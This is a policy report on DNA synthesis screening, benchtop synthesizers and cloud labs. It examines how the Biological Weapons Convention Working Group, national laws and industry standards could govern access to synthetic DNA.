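# DNA Synthesis Screening, Benchtop Synthesizers and the Biological Weapons Convention Working Group

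## What is DNA synthesis screening, and what can the Working Group do about it?

DNA synthesis screening is a security check by providers, the companies that make and ship DNA or RNA to order. Before filling each order, a provider checks the requested sequence and who the customer is. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned biological weapons since 1975, contains nothing about screening. The states bound by the Convention, called States Parties, could take up the subject in the Working Group they created in 2022 to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty.

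Synthetic DNA is a routine laboratory supply. A researcher enters a sequence in a provider's online portal and receives the DNA by post. *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (Carter, Yassif and Isaac, 2023), a study for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), lists farm products, medicines and fuels among the things synthetic DNA helps to develop, and credits it with speeding up tests and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. Scientists who study dangerous pathogens also order parts of those pathogens' sequences, so providers cannot simply refuse every order that looks alarming.

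The trade matters to the Convention because the treaty opened for signature in 1972, when a pathogen had to be obtained from an existing source such as a patient, an animal or a laboratory freezer. Governments therefore built their controls around listing dangerous organisms and licensing the people who keep or export them. As *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* points out, synthetic DNA and RNA (together, nucleic acids) remove the need to start from a live culture. Microbiologists made the poliovirus genome from scratch in 2002. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* traces industry screening to two episodes soon afterwards, the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus and the purchase in 2006 of a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the order properly. Nobody is known to have built a biological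 weapon from synthetic DNA, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, so the case for screening rests on what has become possible rather than on past attacks.

### How a provider screens an order

Screening starts with software that compares the ordered sequence with databases of sequences from controlled organisms and toxins. Under the industry's common protocol, described in IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the software checks the complete sequence of every gene order. Specialists call a sequence that could help someone make a dangerous agent a "sequence of concern".

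The customer check has two levels. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent guidance from governments, industry and standards bodies and finds broad agreement that providers should verify every customer's identity and, when an order includes a sequence of concern, also verify that the customer is a legitimate user and that the intended use makes sense. The second level involves reading publication records, confirming affiliations and consulting sanctions lists.

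Harmless organisms share a lot of genetic material with dangerous relatives, so a match in the database does not prove that an order is dangerous. A human reviewer therefore checks each flagged order, considering both the sequence and the customer. The reviewer can release the order, refuse it, or ask the customer for more information, and can report a suspicious order to the authorities.

Two orders for the same gene can get different decisions because the customers differ. Suppose the screening software matches an ordered gene to a controlled virus, and the buyer is a university virology group. The reviewer finds the group and its papers on that virus on the university's website, and the delivery address is the university's. When asked about the purpose, the group describes a diagnostic test that fits its published work, and the provider ships the gene. Suppose a company then orders the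 same sequence, and the software finds the same match, but the reviewer can find no trace of the company and it does not adequately explain its project. The buyer may be a very new start-up with no harmful intent, but the reviewer cannot establish a legitimate use, and so refuses the order and may report it.

Smallpox is an exception. *Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (Diggans and Leproust, 2019) describes an agreement among members of the industry consortium not to make any sequence whose best match is the smallpox virus, so they would refuse the university group too.

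Comparing sequences is now cheap, with free tools available, but checking customers is still expensive. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. If such savings hold up in daily business, small providers will have a weaker excuse that they cannot afford the staff.

### Who screens today

Most screening is voluntary. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted the common protocol. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports that the consortium has 36 member companies, with about 80 per cent of the global market. Only firms that earn more than $5 million a year from gene synthesis join as voting members. Smaller firms, non-profits and academic institutions can join without a vote. A provider can also follow the protocol without joining.

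The 80 per cent figure is somewhat doubtful, because the trade magazine GEN gave the same share when the Consortium had only its five founders. Either the companies that joined later have kept the share constant as the market grew, or people are still repeating an old number.

The figure is also a share of the market, not of companies. IFP counts roughly 200 gene synthesis providers worldwide, with 33 per cent of the providers of gene-length DNA in China, 25 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union. The Consortium's 36 members are fewer than one in five of the worldwide total, and some of them make machines and sell no DNA. Other providers screen independently, but IFP judges that too few do. Providers have little commercial incentive to screen, because screening costs them money and brings almost no private benefit, while competitors that don't screen can charge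 less.

People disagree about how much protection screening gives when only some providers do it. One view is that a single careless provider undoes the work of all the others. IFP disagrees, arguing that a wrongdoer who cannot tell which providers screen runs a risk with every order, much as car thieves did when a small fraction of cars carried hidden trackers. In IFP's model, however, the benefit stays small until 50 to 60 per cent of providers screen, and IFP wants more than 80 per cent to do so. The exact thresholds are uncertain because the model depends on assumptions about how a wrongdoer would behave. The finding that patchy coverage gives little protection is more reliable, and it counts against relying on voluntary screening.

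Governments have begun to add screening obligations. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers that screen. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded buyers.

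### Benchtop synthesizers and cloud labs

All this assumes that an order passes through a provider, but a benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024) describes the usual design as a computer joined to a liquid handler. The user loads a sequence file, and a controller directs the temperatures and the flow of reagents as the machine builds the strand. Machines that build very short strands chemically have been on sale since the 1980s. Newer machines use enzymes, which produce less toxic waste and make the devices easier to run. One of these, from the company DNA Script, cost $292,000.

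The manufacturer of a benchtop synthesizer sells the device once and then supplies reagents. Unless the machine is designed otherwise, no outsider sees what the owner makes with it. Some buyers want this privacy because their sequences are trade secrets. Carter and colleagues therefore recommended moving the check to the manufacturer, who would vet each buyer, keep verifying users after the sale, and have the device send every sequence for screening before making it. In 2023, only some manufacturers had any safeguards, and all of these were voluntary. The new US policy requires federally funded laboratories to buy machines that refuse any job a verified screener has not authorised, with limited offline use allowed under set conditions. It does not cover machines already in laboratories, a gap that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raises in the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*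 (王, 2026).

How urgent this is depends on how long a piece of DNA benchtop synthesizers can make. In May 2023, Carter and colleagues reported that the machines could reliably make up to 200 bases (letters of the genetic code). Based on more than 30 expert interviews, the researchers forecast that newer devices would very likely make double-stranded DNA of 5,000 to 7,000 base pairs within two to five years, and that 10,000 might be possible within five to ten. Most viral genomes are 10,000 to 200,000 base pairs long. Carter and colleagues also stressed that anyone trying to make a pathogen would face serious technical hurdles beyond obtaining the DNA.

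Later evidence suggests a slower pace. In December 2024, IFP's benchtop report put the working limit at 120 bases, lower than NTI's figure. Professional forecasters working with IFP expected a 5,000-base-pair machine in September 2028, with a middle range from August 2027 to May 2030, and a 10,000-base-pair machine in July 2030. Their median forecast was that only 54 machines of the 5,000-base-pair class would be sold worldwide by 2030.

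There is little evidence from 2026. In a short research submission, *Reagent Supply-Chain Structure for Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, Rossa (2026) counted nine vendors and eleven device families in April, including products still in late development. Some of these devices exceed 1,500 bases, the length above which the Australia Group, whose member states coordinate export licensing, lists such equipment for control. But Rossa repeated the earlier forecasts that assembly at the length of a viral genome was two to five years away. Commercial news suggests that less capable machines are becoming more widely available. SelectScience's *DNA Script expands on-demand DNA synthesis in India* reports a distribution deal for a device that makes single-stranded DNA. NTI forecast that devices would reach 5,000 to 7,000 base pairs between May 2025 and May 2028. A little over half of that period has passed,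 and the forecast is still unconfirmed.

Cloud labs, which are automated laboratories that run experiments for remote customers, raise a different difficulty. The customer submits the experiment as software instructions, robots carry it out, and the lab sends back data or, in some cases, material. If the experiment needs synthetic DNA, the cloud lab may order it, and the DNA provider then checks the lab, an established business with a good name, rather than the person who designed the experiment. If the cloud lab owns a benchtop synthesizer, there may be no order to check. However, the lab's operator knows its customer and has the full instructions for the experiment, which is more than a DNA provider usually learns. The operator could therefore do the check itself, if somebody asks it to.

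### What the Convention already requires

Five articles of the Convention are relevant to these technologies. Under Article I, states agree never to develop, make, keep or acquire biological agents or toxins unless both the kind and the amount suit a peaceful purpose. The ban covers them "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies equally to an agent taken from a freezer and one made with a synthesizer. Because the test is purpose, a vaccine laboratory may hold an agent that a weapons programme may not.

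There is some room to argue about whether the Convention covers synthetic DNA, because a strand of DNA is not yet an agent. Alexanian, Berman and colleagues maintain in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* that it covers both synthetic DNA and RNA. They can point to the 2011 Seventh Review Conference, one of the meetings held roughly every five years at which States Parties take decisions, which declared that Article I applies to all relevant scientific developments. A 2022 summary of past understandings by the Implementation Support Unit, the Convention's small Geneva secretariat, extends the coverage to the "components" of agents, the term closest to DNA.

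Article III forbids states to transfer such agents to any recipient or to help others make them. Earlier Review Conferences named effective national export controls as a suitable way to implement this article. Article IV requires each state to take the measures necessary to prohibit and prevent, on its own territory, what Article I bans. A screening law fits best under Article IV, because the Convention binds governments, while DNA providers answer only to national law. Under Article X, however, states promise each other the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and a screening rule that kept honest laboratories in poorer countries from buying DNA would conflict with it. Article XII provides for reviews of the treaty that take new science into account.

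No inspectorate stands behind these duties. States began negotiating a legally binding protocol in the 1990s, and the talks collapsed in 2001.

### What the Working Group can and cannot do

The Ninth Review Conference created the Working Group in December 2022 and opened it to all States Parties. Its mandate, which the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reprints in full, is to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures", and to make recommendations. It covers seven topics:

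- international cooperation and assistance under Article X
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII, which concerns help for a state exposed to danger by a violation
- organisational, institutional and financial arrangements

DNA synthesis is not on the list, but it fits most easily under scientific developments or national implementation. The mandate also requires that any measure support cooperation, research and economic development and avoid harming them. The Review Conference also asked the Group for recommendations on two standing bodies, one for cooperation under Article X and a science and technology mechanism to review science and advise States Parties. The science and technology mechanism could give synthesis a regular place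 on the agenda even if the Group recommends nothing about screening.

The Working Group decides by consensus, so one delegation can block a text that all the others accept. Delegates agree the report paragraph by paragraph, but only provisionally. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) explains that if the whole report fails, no state is bound by its earlier consent to any part of it. A paragraph on DNA synthesis could therefore fail because of a dispute over another issue.

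The Working Group also has little time left. It had fifteen meeting days a year from 2023 to 2026 and was asked to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. It missed that date and, as CBW Events (2026) recounts, called an extra session at short notice for February 2026. The ninth session followed in August. That left the five days of the tenth session, 7 to 11 December 2026, which NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes as the last available for negotiating the final report.

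The Working Group's report would not require any provider to screen, even if every state accepted it. The report would go to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, or to an earlier Special Conference if states request one, where the States Parties would decide what to do with it. Each government would then have to write rules for its own companies. In August the Chair, Ambassador Frederico S. Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, told delegates that they might need to find decisions that the 2027 conference could put into effect immediately. Anything that needs further preparation may have to wait for the Eleventh Review Conference in 2032.

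## What have states and experts told the Convention's meetings about DNA synthesis?

Several governments have told the Convention's meetings that DNA synthesis needs some form of control. The States Parties agreed on a sentence about it in 2012, but they have never agreed on screening. Most of the direct statements on DNA synthesis date from 2018 or earlier. Delegates in the Working Group have talked more about artificial intelligence, codes of conduct and the design of a science and technology mechanism.

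### Statements before the Working Group

States used to meet twice a year between Review Conferences, first at a Meeting of Experts and then at a Meeting of States Parties towards the end of the year. *The BWC Working Group* (2023), a series of reports by the observer Richard Guthrie for the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), describes the experts' meetings as fairly informal and good for collaboration. However, the Meetings of States Parties could not turn the experts' discussions into agreed conclusions. As a result, most of what states said about synthesis is recorded in papers by individual governments.

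The United States submitted one of the earliest papers, *Synthetic Biology* (2008), to the experts under an agenda item on oversight, education and codes of conduct, so states first considered the field as a question of how researchers should behave.

Screening came up a year later, in a 2009 background paper quoted by Alexanian and colleagues. The paper found "almost industry wide acceptance that screening of orders will be necessary" but two competing views of how to do it. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium and a second trade group, the International Association Synthetic Biology, had each published rules that year. Both sets required companies to check the sequence and the customer and to keep records, but the groups disagreed about whether software could screen orders on its own or an expert had to review the results. AI-assisted customer checks have since raised that question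 again.

Alexanian and colleagues say the background paper was for the 2009 Meeting of Experts. But its number, BWC/MSP/2009/INF.1, lacks the "MX" that marks documents for that meeting, so it was more likely meant for the Meeting of States Parties later that year.

Before the Seventh Review Conference in 2011, governments submitted reports on new science. China (2011) described almost daily developments in biotechnology, including rapid advances in synthetic biology. Germany addressed screening directly. According to Alexanian and colleagues, it described the two industry codes, noted that American guidance to providers was in line with both, and concluded that its existing law on genetic engineering was enough to deter anyone seeking a biological weapon. That law is based on a European directive on the contained use of genetically modified microorganisms, which mainly binds the laboratories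 doing such work. Germany therefore praised voluntary screening but saw no need to require it.

The States Parties came closest to a joint position in 2012. In that year's meeting report, they identified an opportunity to support "the beneficial applications of gene synthesis technologies" while ensuring that their use stays consistent with the Convention's peaceful purpose. Alexanian and colleagues read this as a common understanding that access and control must be balanced. That reading is fair, but the sentence imposes no obligations and does not mention orders, customers or companies. Governments could have accepted it whether they required screening or left providers alone.

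Iran raised the opposite concern at the 2015 Meeting of Experts. It argued that faster ways of reading, making and analysing DNA should bring more cooperation and make vaccines, medicines and diagnostics cheaper to produce in developing countries, and that new science must "in no way, be the pretext to impose any trade limitations". This is part of a long-running dispute over Article X, the Convention's promise of peaceful exchange. According to BWPP, some delegations hold that refusing an export licence for peaceful goods violates the article, while a larger number disagree. Iran's warning did not mention screening but applies directly to it, because providers normally check customers against sanctions lists. A university laboratory in a sanctioned country could therefore lose its order for reasons unrelated to the sequence.

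### The 2018 papers

Governments said the most about synthesis in August 2018, at a two-day expert meeting reviewing science and technology. The United States' *Recent Advances in Gene Editing and Synthesis Technologies and their Implications* (2018) covered several new capabilities that could serve both peaceful and hostile ends. In the passages that Alexanian and colleagues quote, the United States called the ability to synthesise or engineer viruses a "strategic warning" that controls aimed mainly at restricting access to existing pathogens might no longer be enough. It added that many companies in different countries make genes and that legitimate laboratories across the member states depend on them, so improving safety and security would require international discussion.

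Australia suggested in a paper on genome editing that states might manage the risks of synthetic biology by "careful regulation of materials, including the distribution of synthetic DNA". The United Kingdom discussed the manufacture of peptides (short chains of the building blocks of proteins) and considered parallels with the screening of DNA orders.

The most significant paper came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries that represented 127 States Parties. The Movement accepted "a need to regulate" synthetic biology and its underlying technologies, on grounds of ethics and safety as well as security, provided that regulation did not hold back legitimate science, particularly science that benefits developing countries. Venezuela submitted the paper on the Movement's behalf in 2018, as document BWC/MSP/2018/MX.2/WP.12. Alexanian and colleagues cite this document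 but mistakenly place it at the 2012 meeting.

The later date makes the paper more useful as evidence, because it means the Movement accepted regulation after Iran's 2015 warning and during the same round of talks in which the United States called for international discussion. At that point, both the United States and the Movement, the largest bloc in the Convention, thought the technology needed governing.

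Alexanian and colleagues believe that a broad consensus on screening already exists and that the next Review Conference only needs to write it down. They also say that most member states endorse governing synthetic DNA and RNA, but this claim must be based largely on the Non-Aligned paper, since their account includes only a handful of other governments. That paper supports regulating synthetic biology in general, which a state could favour through laboratory licensing, ethics rules or export controls without wanting companies to vet their customers. The statements show that few governments would defend leaving the technology unregulated, but not that governments agree on screening as the remedy. Alexanian and colleagues themselves expect less agreement once states discuss how screening should work in practice.

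Wheeler et al. (2024), in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, report that the industry's protocol appears in the 2009 background paper, a 2012 presentation to the experts and the 2018 American paper. So the idea of screening had been on record at the Convention's meetings for more than thirteen years when the Working Group first met in March 2023.

### The science days of August 2023

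The Working Group discussed science on 11, 14 and 15 August 2023, during its first substantive session. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists 27 numbered working papers for the session (UNODA, 2023). Only Russia's WP.15 has synthetic biology in its title. It concerns the challenges that synthetic biology poses to the Convention's objectives and "practical approaches to overcome them".

Four other papers dealt with scientific advances more generally:

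| Submitted by | Paper | Stated subject |
|---|---|---|
| United States | WP.4 | Advances in science and technology, as background for discussing measures |
| United Kingdom | WP.8 | Examples of developments relevant to a new process of scientific review |
| Iran | WP.12 | Advances in biology and the "urgent need" to make them available to developing countries |
| Azerbaijan, for the Non-Aligned Movement | WP.27 | Measures on scientific and technological developments |

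None of the 27 titles mentions DNA synthesis, screening, benchtop synthesizers, cloud labs or artificial intelligence, but they are broad enough to cover any of these topics.

Delegates referred most often to the American, British and Iranian papers, according to BWPP's *Working Group discussions on scientific and technological (S&T) developments* (2023). Iran had already raised its concern about access in 2022, when it told the Ninth Review Conference that developing countries needed more access to new biological technologies and know-how to narrow the gap with richer members. Many delegations shared this concern in August 2023 and insisted that any scientific review cover benefits as well as risks. Cooperation and assistance received the most attention of all the subjects that overlapped with science.

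The three days were meant for discussing measures that states might take. Much of the time went instead to the proposed science and technology mechanism, and there were long pauses in the plenary when nobody wanted to speak. Apart from the mechanism, the most prominent measure was codes of conduct for scientists, and speakers often cited the Tianjin guidelines, a set of principles for writing such codes. Fifteen years after the American paper on synthetic biology, delegates were still giving much of their attention to how researchers should behave. A code of conduct can include a commitment to buy only from providers that screen, but it does not bind customers who never sign up to it.

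BWPP reports that artificial intelligence was the example from outside the life sciences that delegates cited most often. They expected it to help find cheaper routes to new medicines and detect early signs of an outbreak, but feared it could also help make pathogens more infectious or harder to treat. Delegates also noted that falling costs had spread biological techniques to more industries and put some within reach of people doing their own experiments. This is the closest the account comes to discussing benchtop synthesizers, and it does not mention DNA synthesis, screening or cloud labs. Because the account is a short summary of three days of discussion, a delegate may well have raised one of these topics, but evidently none was a main theme.

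### Whom the delegates heard

The official sessions included expert panels. On 11 August, delegates heard from the World Health Organization, the World Organisation for Animal Health, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. A speaker from the International Atomic Energy Agency followed on the Monday, and two Geneva organisations that connect scientists with diplomats spoke on the Tuesday. BWPP reports that most of the questions were about how such bodies choose their topics, appoint their advisers and pay for their work.

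This information was useful to people designing an advisory body. But no panelist represented a DNA provider, a synthesizer manufacturer or a cloud lab, so delegates had no chance to ask a company what screening costs or how often it turns a customer away. The 2009 background paper, by contrast, had reported presentations on how the companies were developing their screening protocols.

The session's last two days, 17 and 18 August, covered national implementation, the other topic where a screening rule would naturally fit. Officials from South Africa, China, Uganda and Laos described their own countries' experience. According to BWPP, delegations broadly agreed that banning biological weapons in national law is fairly simple but preventing them is harder, and several wanted governments to review their rules regularly. The published summary of the two days records no concrete recommendations.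 It also doesn't record any state arguing that rules written for pathogens stored in laboratories need updating for synthetic DNA, though that argument could easily have followed from the discussion, and the session's official report was purely procedural.

### From 2024 to 2026

The United Kingdom continued to draw the Working Group's attention to particular technologies. When the fourth session opened in August 2024, the UK's new paper on scientific advances worth reviewing was the only science paper published so far (CBW Events, 2024). By then, the officials leading the science talks had circulated an outline of the future mechanism, with square brackets around the parts still in dispute.

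At the sixth session, in August 2025, South Africa made a statement on scientific and technological developments, and Chile submitted a proposal, BWC/WG/6/WP.5, for a plan to strengthen the measures on science, with a focus on biosafety, biocustody and biosecurity. Biosafety means preventing accidents, while biocustody and biosecurity overlap and both concern protecting biological materials from loss, theft or misuse. This protection usually begins with materials that a laboratory already holds, whereas screening happens earlier, when somebody places an order. A state could link the two by extending its biosecurity rules to cover how laboratories acquire DNA.

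Chile's proposal also came late. The catalogue in CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group* dates it to 18 August 2025. A nine-page draft of possible measures on all topics already existed by 7 August, and on 14 August the Implementation Support Unit produced cost estimates for the science measures and the mechanism. From that December onwards, the catalogue, which is incomplete, lists almost nothing but drafts of the final report and procedural papers. The only national working paper it lists from 2026 is Iran's, about attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. States had moved from submitting ideas to negotiating text, so a government that wanted to add something on DNA synthesis had to get it into a draft that any other delegation could block.

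### Expert work outside the official sessions

In February 2024, experts from all five UN regional groups held an unofficial mock meeting of the proposed advisory body in Trieste to show delegates what expert advice could look like. They discussed the benefits and risks of artificial intelligence for biosecurity and international cooperation, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024).

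A separate report of the meeting, InterAcademy Partnership (2024), singles out biological design software and large language models as the AI tools that matter for the Convention. It also cites the 2023 American executive order on AI, which, as Alexanian and colleagues explain, called for a framework to encourage DNA providers to screen. The reasoning is that a design made on a computer can do no harm until somebody makes it physically, and an order for DNA is one of the few points where an outsider can check it. A delegation worried about AI could make the same argument in Geneva.

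UNODA (2026) goes further than most delegations have, warning that AI and automation have made dangerous pathogens easier to design and manipulate, and that small laboratories with little oversight can now do what once took the resources of a state. The evidence on synthesis does not support so strong a claim because, as Carter and colleagues stressed, there are other hurdles besides obtaining the DNA.

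### Benchtop synthesizers and cloud labs in the record

Nearly all the statements from 2009 to 2018 assume that DNA comes from a provider. The United States wrote about an array of international companies, and Australia wrote about distribution. Australia's paper also included "methods for generating novel organisms" among the things that states might regulate, a phrase that could, read generously, cover benchtop synthesizers. Otherwise, little in these statements applies to such machines.

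Outside the meetings, people discuss the problem openly. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* warns that the spread of benchtop synthesizers, together with advances in AI, could let someone make dangerous material without being detected, and finds national and international rules inadequate. It also criticises a White House order of May 2025 for leaving the American screening framework in doubt. The policy of November 2026 has since resolved that doubt for federally funded researchers.

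Cloud labs have received even less attention. They do not appear in the statements that Alexanian and colleagues collected, in BWPP's account of the science days, or in any title in the CBW Events catalogue. Automation does come up, for example in the UNODA paper, but as a general trend in biology, without discussion of who should check a remote customer. A delegation that wanted the Convention to address cloud labs would have almost no earlier statements to build on.

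## What international screening rules have been proposed, and do they fit the Convention?

Alexanian and colleagues make a detailed legal case that the Convention already obliges states to control synthetic DNA and RNA, and that screening does this without obstructing honest research. Two of the four authors, Tessa Alexanian and Piers Millett, work for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation that supplies a free screening tool. IBBIS would therefore earn no sales revenue from a screening rule, but its work would matter more if states adopted one.

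### From the treaty text to screening

The argument begins with Article I, which has no exception for synthetic agents. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty's words take their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention's preamble states the aim of ruling out biological weapons completely. Alexanian and colleagues add that broad treaty terms should keep pace with technology, and that international law applies to new technologies unless a treaty expressly excludes them. The International Court of Justice reasoned this way in 1996, when it held that the law on the use of force applies to all weapons, whatever technology they use.

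Article IV of the Convention requires each state to take "necessary measures." Later Review Conferences agreed that these include legislation, administrative rules and criminal penalties, and should also stop terrorists and criminals. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, separately requires every UN member to control materials that non-state actors could use for biological weapons.

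Article IV also makes it less important whether a strand of DNA is itself an "agent", because a state that must stop people from making a banned virus has good reason to control the materials they would make it from.

Article X limits how far national controls can go, since states must avoid hampering peaceful research and trade. The ban depends on purpose, but a buyer with a hostile purpose is unlikely to admit it, so a government has to judge by what it can observe. Screening checks the sequence and the customer, flags a small number of orders for closer review, and lets the rest proceed. Most of the flagged orders turn out to be legitimate. Alexanian and colleagues argue that without screening, a state must either let every order through, which neglects Article IV, or treat every order as suspect, which conflicts with Article X.

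States can also regulate the laboratories that use the DNA, as Germany does, or rely on criminal law. The argument therefore shows that screening is a lawful and sensible way to carry out Article IV, but not that a state without screening is in breach. The chapter is inconsistent on this point. It recommends that states recognise screening as consistent with the Convention, but concludes that they should require screening in order to comply.

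### Objections to the argument

The argument fails at its first step if Article I is read narrowly. The article bans agents that have "no justification" for peaceful purposes. On the narrow reading, any peaceful justification, however minor, exempts the material from the ban. Article IV would then give no reason to restrict the material, and Article X would favour supplying it.

Alexanian and colleagues reply that states don't behave as if this were the law. They cite a 2021 analysis by Raxter, which found that governments weigh the benefits of risky research against the possible harm and add controls accordingly. But state practice counts most in treaty interpretation when it shows that the parties agree, and practice on synthetic DNA is patchy. A stronger reply is that three Review Conferences called for effective national export controls, which routinely restrict goods with peaceful uses.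 If the narrow reading were right, the States Parties would have repeatedly recommended something that Article X discourages.

Developing countries' fear of trade barriers is harder to answer. Alexanian and colleagues respond that screening delays few orders and that reviewers clear most of those after a closer look. This response is more convincing for sequence checks than for customer checks, because a reviewer will find it harder to verify a new laboratory with few publications than a famous university. Such laboratories are probably more common in poorer countries. Alexanian and colleagues also accept national sanctions as a legitimate ground for refusing an order, which is close to what Iran objected to in 2015. They give no figures on how often customers in poorer countries face delays or refusals, which makes the objection hard to settle.

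Most providers in poorer countries may never have been asked to screen. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known providers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. The total of 700 is far above IFP's count of about 200, perhaps because it includes companies that sell only short strands. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries described little or no screening by the providers they used. Zakaria and colleagues, some of whom also work for organisations that supply screening tools, attribute this largely to cost and missing or unclear rules, and find little sign of opposition to screening. They warn that providers may give up if governments demand the most advanced practices from the start. They propose starting with a basic sequence check, a simple identity check and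 record-keeping, and adding more over time.

Some American proposals are likely to deepen some delegates' suspicion that controls are a way of protecting rich countries' industries. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* estimates that US customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and recommends using access to that market to spread screening abroad. It also recommends tax incentives and export credit for independent screening services, nearly all of which are American. The plan could still work well as security policy.

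States can also mention screening without accepting a duty to require it. Alexanian and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement among the States Parties specifically addresses screening. They point instead to the broad consensus they see in states' earlier remarks, but a favourable remark in Geneva commits a government to very little, so national law is better evidence of what states are willing to require.

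### What national control lists cover

Alexanian and colleagues reviewed national laws and found that states treat DNA that crosses a border differently from DNA that stays within the country. Every country they know to have a synthesis company has nucleic acids on its export control list. About 40 per cent of UN members have an export list for biological materials, but the researchers did not check how many of those lists cover DNA.

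Domestic lists control who may make, keep or move dangerous agents inside a country, and they usually name only whole pathogens. The lists of Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea do not explicitly include synthetic DNA. The lists of Canada, Singapore, Germany, Switzerland and several other countries also leave it out, though the legal definitions there seem broad enough to cover it.

The exceptions are the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Denmark, Hungary and South Africa. British law requires people to notify the government before they keep or use certain DNA from listed organisms. France requires permission to produce or transport listed material, including viral sequences longer than 800 base pairs.

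An export list has some of the effect of a screening law, because a provider must check the sequence and the customer's location to know whether an order needs a licence. Suppose a Japanese provider receives orders from Seoul and Osaka for the same gene, which is on the export list but not on Japan's domestic list. The provider must deal with export licensing before it can ship to Seoul. Any screening of the Osaka order would be voluntary, even though a misuser in Osaka would be just as dangerous as one in Seoul.

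### What the Review Conference could adopt

Alexanian and colleagues make three proposals. The first is a statement by the next Review Conference calling on states to adopt laws and other measures so that anyone who makes, transfers or stockpiles synthetic DNA and RNA that could be misused screens orders. Much of the wording comes from earlier agreements on Article IV, so delegates would recognise it. Under the draft, states should also avoid restricting transfers for peaceful purposes, and Alexanian and colleagues suggest including the same text under both Article IV and Article X. If the conference adopts no Final Declaration, as happened in 2022, the text could go elsewhere in its report.

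The phrase "calls upon" would make this a political commitment, which would still help a government defend a screening law against complaints under Article X. But the draft asks people to screen "orders", and users of benchtop synthesizers can make DNA without ordering it, so the text would need a separate phrase about machines.

The second proposal is a forum where governments, companies, scientists and non-profits could compare good practice. States could give screening its own year in the next work programme, spread it across several topics, create a dedicated working group or assign it to a new standing body. A forum would commit governments to less than the statement would, since a state can discuss screening without promising to require it. It could also provide the missing evidence on refused orders, if companies were willing to share it.

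The third proposal is to cover domestic and international transfers equally. At a minimum, the statement would mention both. States could go further by copying the DNA wording of their export lists into their domestic lists. Ideally, under the proposal, governments would move beyond lists of named pathogens and describe the harmful biological functions they want to control. The proposal does not involve the Convention writing a model national law, because countries differ and usually make such rules themselves.

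### Standards, tools and health guidance

Outside the Convention, the closest thing to a worldwide rule is ISO 20688-2, which the International Organization for Standardization published in March 2024. Zakaria and colleagues call it the first globally negotiated technical standard with requirements for screening orders. It deals mainly with product quality but includes a section on biosafety and biosecurity. Alexanian and colleagues quote its central sentence: "all DNA producers should use a sequence screening mechanism". Under the standard, when an order raises concern, the producer should obtain a written description of the intended use, confirm that the customer has suitable safety and security controls, and look into the customer's affiliation or research history.

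In ISO's drafting rules, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement, so even a company that follows the standard has some latitude on that sentence. The standard doesn't bind governments either. It could become binding if a national law or purchasing contract referred to it. That may be its main value to the States Parties, who could cite an existing text without negotiating technical details in Geneva.

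The IBBIS Common Mechanism, launched in 2024, gives providers free software for basic sequence screening, and IBBIS is also developing tools for checking customers. Experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America helped design the Common Mechanism. Zakaria et al. explain that IBBIS hosts it in Switzerland so that it does not appear to belong to any one country's system. This partly answers the worry about American control. But Wheeler et al., who describe the tool, conclude that providers need further incentives, particularly outside the United States.

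The World Health Organization treats screening as part of responsible research. Its 2022 guidance includes a scenario in which researchers make a hybrid virus using DNA from a provider outside the industry consortium, and explains how screening could have avoided the risk. The guidance is not legally binding, but health ministries may find it easier to accept than a text written by arms control officials, especially in countries that distrust export controls.

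### National and regional rules

The United States issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010, updated it in 2023, and made screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024. An executive order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the 2024 framework within 90 days. The replacement was issued in November 2026, 15 months after that deadline.

The new policy relies less on suppliers' own assurances. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and verify screening services, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Suppliers must check orders of 50 or more nucleotides, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. According to NTI, violators can lose federal funding immediately and remain ineligible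 for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. NIST may struggle to do all this because, as Drew Endy of Stanford University notes in a quote reported by 王, it has a lot to do in a short time and no certainty of funding.

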